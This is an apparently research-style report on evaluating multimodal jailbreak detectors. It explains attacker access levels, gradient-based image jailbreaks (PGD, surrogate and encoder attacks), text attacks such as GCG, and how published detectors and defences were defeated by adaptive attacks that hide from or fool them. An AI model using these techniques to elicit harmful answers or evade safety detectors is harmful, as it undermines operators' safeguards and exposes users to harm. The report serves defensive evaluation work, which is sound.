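# Testing multimodal jailbreak detectors against white-box and black-box attackers

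## Multimodal jailbreaks, detectors and levels of attacker access

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. Developers train VLMs to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model answer such a request anyway, through the wording, the picture or the combination of the two. A jailbreak detector computes a score from the input, the model's internal calculations or its answer, and flags the request when the score passes a threshold. The operator can then block the request or withhold the answer.

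Whether a detector works depends heavily on how much access the attacker has. Someone who can only upload pictures and read replies has much less information than someone with copies of both the model and the detector. Researchers disagree about which attacker a test should assume. Some argue for one who knows the detector and can compute with it directly. Others think that real attackers mostly send inputs and observe the outputs, so tests should do the same. Still others argue that an attacker with full control would have little reason to evade a detector, because altering the model is easier.

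### From picture to answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an old tool and types "What is this for?" At 224 by 224 pixels and three colour channels, the photograph is a list of 150,528 numbers. A vision encoder, which is a neural network for images, divides it into patches and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. The language model cannot use those vectors directly. It works on embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens, and tokens are words or pieces of words. A small network called the projector therefore converts the encoder's output into vectors of the right kind. In notation adapted from *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the two steps are

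Z = P(E(I))

where I is the image, E the encoder, P the projector and Z the resulting sequence of visual tokens.

From this point, the model processes the picture and the question in the same way. In Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token". The whole sequence passes through a stack of layers, each of which replaces the vector at every position with a new one that also draws on earlier positions. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

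VLM designs differ mostly in how they connect the vision encoder to the language model. LLaVA, an early open VLM, used a single linear layer as its projector (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025) uses a two-layer network that merges each 2×2 block of visual features into one token. It also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the hidden states in the first three layers of the language model. A detector that scored only the visual tokens at the language model's input would miss the influence of these added features.

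### Where a detector can sit

The earliest point at which a detector can run is before the protected vision-language model (VLM) processes the request. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) runs the picture and the text through a separate CLIP encoder (CLIP is a network OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions) and scores the pair from those features. The operator can therefore reject a request without spending compute on the VLM.

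A detector can also use the VLM's hidden states. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) takes the vectors at the last input position after one pass through the layers, before the VLM generates any text. The vectors there can carry information from all the earlier input, including the image.

An output detector, often a second language model, classifies the VLM's answer as harmful or not. It can check for harm directly, because the harm is the text itself, but the VLM must first answer every request, even when the operator will discard the answer.

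JailGuard compares the VLM's responses to several altered copies of the same input. The idea is that a finely tuned attack tends to break when the picture or wording changes a little, so the responses diverge, while the answers to an ordinary question stay much the same. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it is slow. When Azov and colleagues reproduced it, each input required eight generations and took a median of about 12.9 seconds.

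### Gradients, pixels and tokens

An attacker who holds the model's weights (its learned parameters) can do better than guess. The usual first step is to choose a target text, such as the opening of a compliant answer, and to define a loss that measures how far the model is from producing it:

L(θ, x, y) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the input, θ is the weights, yᵢ is the i-th token of the target text, and p is the probability that the model assigns to that token given the input and the earlier target tokens. The loss is close to zero when the model is almost certain to produce the target, and it grows as the target becomes less likely. The target usually needs to contain only the opening of a harmful response, because Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins with harmful text continues it without further help from the attacker.

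The gradient of this loss with respect to the image has one entry for each of the 150,528 pixel values. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation, which developers also use in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass through the language model, the projector and the encoder. An attacker uses the gradient to adjust the image while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights on fixed examples.

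The standard way to use the gradient is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied on image classifiers. For a jailbreak the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

In this formula, xₜ is the image after t steps and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the step size α in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection Π then puts the image back inside the allowed set, which usually contains every valid image whose pixel values all lie within ε of those in the original image x₀ (‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε). Mądry and colleagues use a plus sign instead of a minus because they wanted to raise a classifier's loss on the correct label.

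If a pixel starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and ε is 16 levels, the projection keeps it between 84 and 116 however many steps the attack runs, by moving any value outside that range to the nearest end. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) used this limit in one of their attacks in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They started from a photograph of a panda and optimized it for 5,000 steps on a small set of derogatory sentences. The resulting image also made MiniGPT-4, another early open VLM, comply with harmful instructions on subjects the sentences did not cover.

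Whether to limit how much an attacker can change an image depends on what the attacker is assumed to want. The limit matters when someone plants an image for another person's model to process and wants it to look ordinary. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a user jailbreaking a chatbot for private purposes doesn't need stealth, and so can change the pixels freely. Their own attack had no effective limit. It succeeded every time within 500 steps on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and a third VLM, although they counted any output containing the target words as a success, which is an easy standard. More recently, in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) optimised a single image to work across many harmful prompts and reached success rates of up to 93% on certain models.

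Attackers cannot adjust text in small steps as they can an image. A pixel can go from 100 to 101, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a small change quite well. Tokens are entries in a vocabulary, with nothing in between. An attacker can still compute a gradient with respect to a token's embedding, but following it will almost never lead to the embedding of a real token. The attacker has to swap in a different token, which is a large change, and the gradient predicts the effects of large changes poorly. The typical method therefore uses the gradient to list promising swaps, tests them on the model, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

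Gradient attacks on text take a lot of computation. When Qi and colleagues ran a text attack with the same objective and number of steps as their image attack, it took roughly 12 times as much computation. GCG, the best-known of these attacks, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimise a 20-token suffix, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested two earlier text attacks on problems they had already solved by brute force, and the better attack solved about 11% of them. Nasr and colleagues still called gradient attacks on text unreliable in 2025, though their own version beat one defence 96% of the time.

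Images also give an attacker more possible inputs than text does. Qi and colleagues calculated that an image taking up 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4 can have about 10^362,507 different sets of pixel values, while 32 tokens of text from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow 10^128 combinations. A larger space is harder to search blindly, but the gradient lets an attacker use it.

Some models, known as fusion models, convert images into discrete tokens, as they do text, and that conversion has no useful gradient. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got around this by replacing the conversion step with a smooth approximation during the attack. Their images made Chameleon, a fusion model from Meta, give harmful information for 72.5% of prompts. A step that blocks gradients may therefore not stop an attacker who can build a substitute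 for it.

### The ladder of access

An attacker's position towards a VLM and its detector falls somewhere on the following scale.

| Access | What the attacker has | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Answers, refusals and blocks | Trial and error |
| Scores | Numbers as well, such as token probabilities or the detector's score | Guided search and estimated gradients |
| Surrogate gradients | The weights of some other model | Optimising an input there and sending it to the target |
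| Gradients of the model but not the detector | The weights of the VLM, or of its encoder | Optimising for a harmful answer, with no direct way to optimise against the flag |
| Gradients of both | The weights of the VLM and of the detector | Optimising for a harmful answer and a low detector score together |
| Write access to the weights | The means to alter the parameters that an operator will deploy | Weakening refusals or planting a backdoor |
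| Control of the serving code | The means to alter the program that runs the model and the detector | Skipping the detector or ignoring its flag |

An attacker who sees only the detector's decisions can still try many attacks. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that write the harmful request as text in an image and pair it with an innocent prompt. These attacks need no gradients and very little computation.

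With scores, an attacker can estimate a gradient from outside. The method is to nudge the input up by a small amount δ and then down by the same amount, and to compare the losses:

[L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)] / 2δ

Applying this to one pixel value at a time takes two queries per value, or about 300,000 for a single gradient of a 224-by-224-pixel colour image. Attackers therefore look for ways to use fewer queries. Liu and colleagues cite one such method, Zer0-Jack, which optimises only certain regions of the image.

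In a surrogate attack, the attacker computes exact gradients, but on a different model from the target. The attacker optimises an image on a VLM that anyone can download and hopes that it also works on the target. Encoder access is more favourable because the attacker has one of the target's own components. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) needed only the vision encoder for the attack in *Jailbreak in pieces*. They adjusted a harmless-looking picture until its embedding lay close to that of harmful content, then added a generic text prompt. Developers often build VLMs on public encoders such as CLIP, so an attacker can have access to the encoder even when the language model is closed.

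The next distinction on the scale, between access to gradients of the model alone and access to gradients of both model and detector, is older than VLMs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), on detectors for image classifiers, defines a zero-knowledge attacker, who attacks the unprotected model, unaware of the detector, and a perfect-knowledge attacker, who knows the detector's parameters and tries to defeat model and detector at once. It also defines an attacker between these two, who knows how the defender trained the detector but has no copy of it. This attacker could train a similar detector and use it as a surrogate.

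An attacker who has the weights of both the model and the detector may still lack a usable gradient. If the detector scores the finished answer, gradients cannot pass from the score back to the pixels, because the model makes a discrete choice of each output token in between. SALLIE's score is an average of the share of malicious examples among an input's nearest neighbours, and that share changes in jumps. In either case, the attacker would need a smooth approximation of the kind that Rando and colleagues built, or would have to rely on queries.

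### "Black-box with gradient access"

Papers sometimes describe an attacker as black-box but also give that attacker gradients. Taken literally, this contradicts the definitions used by Nasr and colleagues, in which a black-box attacker has no direct access to the target's parameters or gradients and a white-box attacker has both. The description makes sense only for an attacker with intermediate access, and it can refer to two quite different kinds of attacker at that level.

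Papers use "black-box" for attackers with different levels of access. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows black-box attackers to use surrogate models, so they can compute gradients from the surrogate but not from the target. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) applies the term to an attacker who generates adversarial examples for the unprotected network without knowing about the detector. This attacker may have all of the network's weights, so the attack is black-box only with respect to the detector.

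An attacker who uses gradients from a surrogate model can't be sure that the image will work on the target at all. One who has the target's own gradients can be fairly sure of getting a harmful answer, and is unsure only whether the detector will flag the attack. A detector's result against one of these attackers is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against the other, so it is useful to describe access to the model and access to the detector separately, as the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) does.

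### Reading weights and changing them

The levels of access up to gradients of both the model and the detector differ in what an attacker can find out, while write access and control of the serving code concern what an attacker can alter. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, treats knowledge and capabilities as separate attributes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and a presentation by Vassilev lists control of the training set, the model and the source code among the capabilities, along with query access. An attacker can have the power to alter a system without being able to inspect it. For instance, someone who slips examples into a training set changes the weights without reading them.

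The term "white-box" often covers both attacks that alter the model and attacks that only craft inputs. Liu and colleagues include fine-tuning among the things an attacker with full access can do. Xu and colleagues give their white-box attacker access to parameters and gradients but rule out fine-tuning. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) draws a more useful distinction between training-stage attacks, which tamper with data or parameters, and inference-stage attacks, which generally rely on crafted inputs alone.

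In this report, write access means the ability to change what other people run. Downloading an open-weight model does not give an attacker write access, even though anyone who downloads one can retrain their own copy. An attacker who wants harmful answers for private use can run the altered copy without a detector. To affect other people, an attacker must get the altered weights onto a server that those people use, or into a repository from which their operator downloads.

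"White-box" and "black-box" can also describe a defender's access to the model. Azov and colleagues call SALLIE a "white-box" detector because the defender must be able to extract the VLM's hidden states. Xu and colleagues likewise distinguish black-box and white-box defenders, separately from their two kinds of attacker. A white-box detector may therefore have been tested only against black-box attacks, or against no live attacker at all. The main test of SALLIE used a fixed set of about 2,550 inputs, mostly from existing benchmarks, so the label does not indicate how well it would withstand an attacker with gradient access. It does hint at the access an attacker might have, because SALLIE works only on open-weight VLMs that the defender hosts, and outsiders can download the same VLM. They would then have the model's gradients, while the operator could keep the detector's reference examples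 and threshold private.

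## How a detector's failure is measured

A detector can miss a malicious input or flag a benign one. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called the detection rate, is the share of malicious inputs that it flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Both rates depend on the score threshold for flagging an input, and lowering the threshold to catch more attacks also produces more false alarms. Operators therefore often start from the FPR they can tolerate. For a 5% FPR, they score a set of benign inputs and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of those inputs exceed.

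Papers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random malicious input scores higher than a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every malicious input scores higher than every benign one.

The attack success rate (ASR) is about the model's answers. Weng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MMJ-Bench*, a benchmark of VLM jailbreaks and defences, define it as the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds in drawing out harmful content. The joint success rate adds the detector:

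J = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢuᵢ

Here N is the number of harmful requests, hᵢ is 1 if request i produces harmful output, and uᵢ is 1 if the detector does not flag it. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) uses this measure for attacks on a text-only detector.

### Counting joint success

Suppose that 60 of 100 harmful requests produce harmful output and that the detector fails to flag 50 of the 100. If all 50 flagged requests are among the 60, 10 harmful answers get past the detector. If all 50 unflagged requests are among the 60, 50 do. The joint success rate is therefore between 10% and 50%, and the two separate rates are not enough to narrow that range.

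Multiplying them gives 30%, which is right only if the two outcomes are uncorrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two safeguards that receive the same input, and it applies equally to a model and its detector:

J = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

In the example p is 0.6, q is 0.5, and the correlation ρ can be anything from about −0.82 to +0.82.

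The correlation varies a lot in practice. One attack that Derya and Sunar tried evaded the detector on all 100 requests but drew out no harmful output. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studied prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that a model processes. It found that the injections two detectors missed worked 39% to 44% of the time, about as often as those they caught (37% to 46%). Multiplying the evasion rate by the attack success rate would have given roughly the right answer there, but confirming that requires the joint count.

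The count also has to come from an attack on the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards one at a time and found that all six failed on 47.3% of requests. When they attacked the six together, the attack succeeded on 57.3%.

Success rates also depend on the denominator. Derya and Sunar report a 53.4% success rate for their strongest attack, but that is a percentage of the 88 requests for which the attack produced a candidate prompt. It succeeded on 47 of the original 100 requests. A simpler version succeeded on 50.0% of 94 requests, which is also 47.

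### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is malicious and that a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are malicious, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 benign inputs. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are correct, or about 9%. This share is called the precision, and it depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Share of inputs that are malicious | Precision at 5% FPR | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.05% FPR |
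|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% | 66% |

All the figures assume a TPR of 95%. The AUROC would be the same in every row because it does not depend on how common attacks are. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes this point with a similar calculation. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports the same fall in precision for an actual prompt-injection detector, from 89.3% when one input in ten was malicious to 7.0% when one in a thousand was.

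Precision also depends on which benign inputs the detector receives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, tested at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, its precision was 11.7% if the other runs were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard cases.

Companies that run detectors on real traffic aim for very few false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system built at Anthropic flagged 0.05% of production traffic. A 1% false-alarm budget is twenty times that rate. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic were weighted ten times as heavily as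 missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on benign cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks.

### The "Beyond AUROC" study

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how published detectors perform under false-positive budgets of 5% and 1%. All four detectors use a language model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's hidden states, layer by layer, with those of stored benign and malicious prompts.
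- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces with reference gradients.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the hidden states.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states.

The researchers ran the detectors on four open chat models and twelve families of text-only jailbreak prompts. They also included a baseline that flags improbable wording.

They first set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. With those thresholds, MTK's FPR on benign prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users, was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. On WildChat, another collection of real-user prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. Setting a threshold on only 200 prompts could produce an FPR of up to about 9% by chance alone, but most combinations exceeded that too.

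Setting the thresholds on real-user prompts brought the FPR back to around 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. At the 1% FPR budget, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK on Llama-3 caught 17.4%, although its average AUROC was 0.962.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks at a low FPR. If every attack scores above 94% of benign inputs and below the other 6%, the AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that allows a 5% FPR catches no attacks. MTK came close to this with one family of attacks on Llama-2, for which its AUROC was 0.942. It caught 11.4% of them at an FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at an FPR of 7.6%.

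Tehabsim and colleagues also replaced 200 of MTK's 800 stored malicious examples with prompts resembling that family. On Llama-3, detection of the family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. An average over attack families can therefore hide a family that the detector misses almost entirely.

The study excludes detector-aware attacks, so its attacker submits published jailbreak prompts without optimising them against the detector. This makes the low detection rates more worrying, and it means the high rates are little evidence of how a detector would perform against an attacker who adapts. The study measures how many attack prompts the detectors flag but not how many unflagged prompts elicit harmful responses, so its results are not joint success rates.

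### What zero successes can show

If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails on all of n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack succeeds in 0 of 20 requests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 14%. With 0 successes in 100 requests, the bound is about 3%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 requests without a success, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995.

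The requests have to be independent. One family in *Beyond AUROC* had 500 prompts that all carried the same request with different suffixes, so Tehabsim and colleagues built another set with 850 different requests. The bound also applies only to the attack the tester ran. A stronger attack could succeed on the same requests, however many times the weaker one failed.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A detector that flags none of 100 benign inputs could still have an FPR of 3%. At that rate, if 1 input in 1,000 were malicious, about 97% of the detector's flags would be wrong, even with a TPR of 95%.

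### Errors by the judge

Most tests use another model, called a judge, to decide whether an output is harmful. Judges can give very different answers. Weng and colleagues scored the same VLM outputs with GPT-4 and with a classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. FigStep, an attack that puts the request into an image as text, had an average success rate of 51.7% with GPT-4 as the judge and 25.1% with the classifier. It ranked second of eight attack set-ups with one judge and seventh with the other.

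*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 outputs. The HarmBench classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful outputs, and 83.5% of the outputs it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general chat models used as judges flagged between 6% and 65% of the harmful outputs. Gao suggests multiplying a reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. This helps when a judge flags too many outputs, but not when it misses most of the harmful ones.

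The correction is also unreliable when attacks rarely succeed, because a judge's precision depends on the base rate, just as a detector's does. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier labelled about 16% of harmless outputs as harmful. If it made errors at that rate on a defence that stopped every attack, the measured success rate would be about 16% instead of zero. The real error would probably be smaller, since a plain refusal should be easier to recognise than many of the outputs in Gao's sample.

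A judge's false positives accumulate when an attacker tries many times and the tester stops at the first output the judge calls harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this with 6,642 human labels. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack, which submits many random variations of a request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. The researchers labelled only outputs that another judge had already called harmful, so their finding that judges do little better than chance applies to difficult cases, not to outputs in general.

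The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as harm. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 outputs that HarmBench labeled harmful and found that only 3 contained harm that someone could act on. Successful attacks can also be undercounted when a judge declines to give a label. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a judge declined to label 490 outputs, and a second judge rated 360 of them as successful attacks. Treating the missing labels as failed attacks would have made the safeguards look better than they were.

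If the same model serves as both output detector and judge, with the same threshold, it flags every output it classifies as harmful, so the joint success rate is zero by construction.

### Success against the attacker's budget

Attackers can usually do better by making more attempts. If each random variation of a prompt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts the attacker was allowed.

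*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within its first B calls to the target model. It compares Best-of-N with TAP, which uses another language model to rewrite prompts, on Llama-3.1-8B. With 5 calls, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. A tester who reported results for only one of these call limits could therefore have judged either attack stronger.

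Queries are the right measure of budget for an attacker who can only send inputs. An attacker with gradients can run thousands of optimisation steps on a private copy without querying the operator's system, so steps need a separate curve. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which studies image classifiers, argues for plotting the whole curve because a defence that breaks after 100 steps is more resistant than one that breaks after 10, even if both end with zero accuracy.

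Image attacks also have a perturbation budget, the limit ε on how far each pixel value may move. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports how success varied with this limit and with the number of steps, for an attack that makes commercial models misread images rather than jailbreaking them. Average success rose from 4% at a limit of 4 levels out of 255 to 28.3% at 8, 60% at 16 and 80% at 32. With the limit fixed at 16, success was 29.0% after 50 steps, 60.0% after 300 and 62.3% after 500. The small gain after 300 steps suggests that extra steps would add little, but a test that stopped at 50 would have measured less than half the success rate reached at 500.

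Such curves can also reveal a badly run attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends checking that doubling the number of steps no longer improves the attack and that a larger perturbation budget does. Every image allowed at a limit of 16 is also allowed at 64, so the best possible attack cannot get worse as the limit rises. In *MMJ-Bench*, however, the average success rate of one image jailbreak fell from 41.5% at 16 to 39.5% at 64, as scored by GPT-4. The researchers had mostly optimised the images on one VLM and tested them on others. A higher limit doesn't guarantee that such images will work better on the other models, so the drop isn't evidence that those models resist larger perturbations.

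The guide also advises extending the perturbation axis until attacks reach 100% success. This makes sense for an image classifier, because an attacker with no perturbation limit can replace the whole image. Jailbreaks against a model with a detector may never reach 100%, since for some requests there might be no input that both elicits a harmful response and evades the detector.

When the attackers are people, testers can measure their effort in queries or hours. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to an older Anthropic system and 2 in 226,000 to a newer design. The rate per query fell by about half, but the comparison is rough because testers found only two vulnerabilities in the newer design.

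Each curve for a detector should show joint success at a stated FPR, because a looser threshold can make any attack look stronger. Recording how many flags the attacker triggered before succeeding is also useful. An attacker flagged on each of the first 49 queries may lose the account long before the fiftieth gets a harmful answer, while one whose first 49 queries were refused but not flagged can keep trying.

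## The case for attackers who know the detector

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should not depend on a secret design, so that it would do no harm if an enemy captured the system. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. In *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, Petitcolas defines it as the rule that only the choice of key should protect a message and that designers should treat everything else as public.

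Some researchers apply the same rule to detectors, assuming that the attacker knows how the detector works and measuring how much protection is left. But a detector has nothing quite like a key. An operator can change the threshold quickly, but the detector still gives every input the same score. Changing the weights means retraining, and a second detector trained in the same way may well make the same mistakes. Tests in this tradition therefore usually give the attacker the weights too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sets a lower minimum, under which the attacker should at least know the architecture and the training method and be able to send queries.

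The view's second premise is that a defence is only as good as its result against the strongest attack. An attacker needs one method that works, while the defender has to stop all of them. Suppose that one attack succeeds on 30 of 100 harmful requests and another succeeds on 30 different ones. A tester who reports the better attack reports 30%, but someone who can try both succeeds on 60%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each input and then averaging. For success rates, that is

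(1/N) Σᵢ maxₐ S(a, i)

where S(a, i) is 1 if attack a succeeds on request i and 0 if it fails.

They also object to tests that artificially limit the attacker's computation. If an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, they do not count the first defence as more robust. Nasr and colleagues agree in *The Attacker Moves Second*, saying that a defence that falls to a cluster of GPUs running for 24 hours isn't secure in any deep sense. A tester can still plot attack success against budget, as long as they run the attack until the curve is flat.

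The third premise is that a fixed set of attacks tests a detector on prompts and images that worked on earlier models, so a developer can score well by blocking those in particular. An extreme case would be a detector that stores every prompt in a benchmark and flags exact matches. Its detection rate on the benchmark would be 100% and its FPR close to zero, but changing one word of a prompt would defeat it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) state an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still weak.

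### Ten broken detectors

Much of the support for this view comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Classifying such images correctly had proved difficult, and by 2017 some researchers were trying to detect them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, mostly on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and defeated all ten.

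One of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested used the activations of the classifier's inner layers, much as some jailbreak detectors use a language model's hidden states. It caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. When they designed the attack to fool both the classifier and the detector, they defeated the detector completely, and the altered photographs still looked the same as the originals.

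Another detector relied on a statistical difference between normal and adversarial MNIST digits. The difference came from the dataset, because the border pixels of MNIST images are nearly always exactly zero and the attacks had been changing them. An attacker could avoid creating this difference by leaving the border alone. The difference did not exist on CIFAR-10.

The detector that was hardest to evade switched off random parts of the classifier and checked whether its predictions stayed the same. The first detector-aware attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner found that the attack's loss function was hard to optimise, replaced it and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the images needed about five times as much distortion, which was still too little for a person to see. A tester who had stopped after the first attack would have greatly overestimated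 the detector.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

A gradient attack can fail even when some inputs would beat the defence. Suppose a developer rounds a detector's score down to the nearest hundredth. The detector flags almost exactly the same inputs as before, but the rounded score is flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives no information about how to lower the score. A tester may record a failed attack, although every jailbreak that could evade the detector before the change still can.

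An attacker has two easy ways around a detector's rounding of its scores. One is to ignore the rounding and use the gradient of the original score. The other is to compare scores at points far enough apart that the rounded score changes.

Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated and describe three causes. Steps and other discontinuities can make gradients missing or wrong. Random choices inside the defence can make each gradient unreliable. Very long chains of computation can make gradients extremely small or extremely large. Attackers can replace the step with a smooth substitute when computing gradients, average over many random draws, or rewrite the problem to remove the long computation.

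"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed, without mathematical proof, to be secure against an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

One of the six defences replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Small changes to a pixel usually leave the row unchanged. The developers had reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0%. The developers had also reported 80% when they combined the method with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images. The true figure was at most 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves by itself, because the model had learned to resist only a weak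 attack.

Some test results suggest that a defence is hiding its gradients. An attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that doesn't, and many small steps should do at least as well as one large step. Random guessing shouldn't find successful inputs that a gradient attack misses. If the results differ from any of these expectations, the attack probably failed because it was weak, not because the defence is good. For instance, an ordinary gradient attack could fail against SALLIE only because SALLIE's score changes in jumps.

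### Defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues checked whether these tests were good enough by attacking thirteen defences from major conferences, and they got past all thirteen using existing techniques. The developers' own attacks had mostly used unsuitable loss functions, too few steps or methods copied from attacks on other defences.

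Several of the thirteen defences included a detector. One added random noise to an image and checked whether the classifier's scores changed more than they would for a normal image. Its developers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce images that are either unusually sensitive to noise or unusually confident, and that the detector caught both kinds. They adjusted each image until its class scores matched those of a normal image from another class. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images. After they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, which was below its rate of false alarms on normal images.

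JailGuard compares a VLM's answers to altered copies of an input, and it depends on a similar assumption that attacks are fragile. An attacker who knew this could look for inputs that work on all the copies. The image result doesn't show that such an attack would succeed on JailGuard, but it shows why catching existing jailbreaks is not enough.

Another detector combined a noise check with a count of the steps needed to change the classifier's prediction. The developers had tested it with a four-term loss, which is very hard to minimise because progress on one term can undo progress on another. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched along the straight line between the original image and an adversarial image that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, with no detections.

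In a third case, the detectors held up better. Their developers had trained them on attacked images and had run a sensible adaptive test. At a false positive rate of 5%, switching the attack to a better loss function reduced accuracy from the original 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for the other. The original figures were too high, but the second version in particular kept much of its robustness.

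Adversarial training also held up in the 2018 tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still robust in practice, but hard to scale to large models and effective only against the kinds of attack used in training. The paper concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness well enough for deployed multimodal systems.

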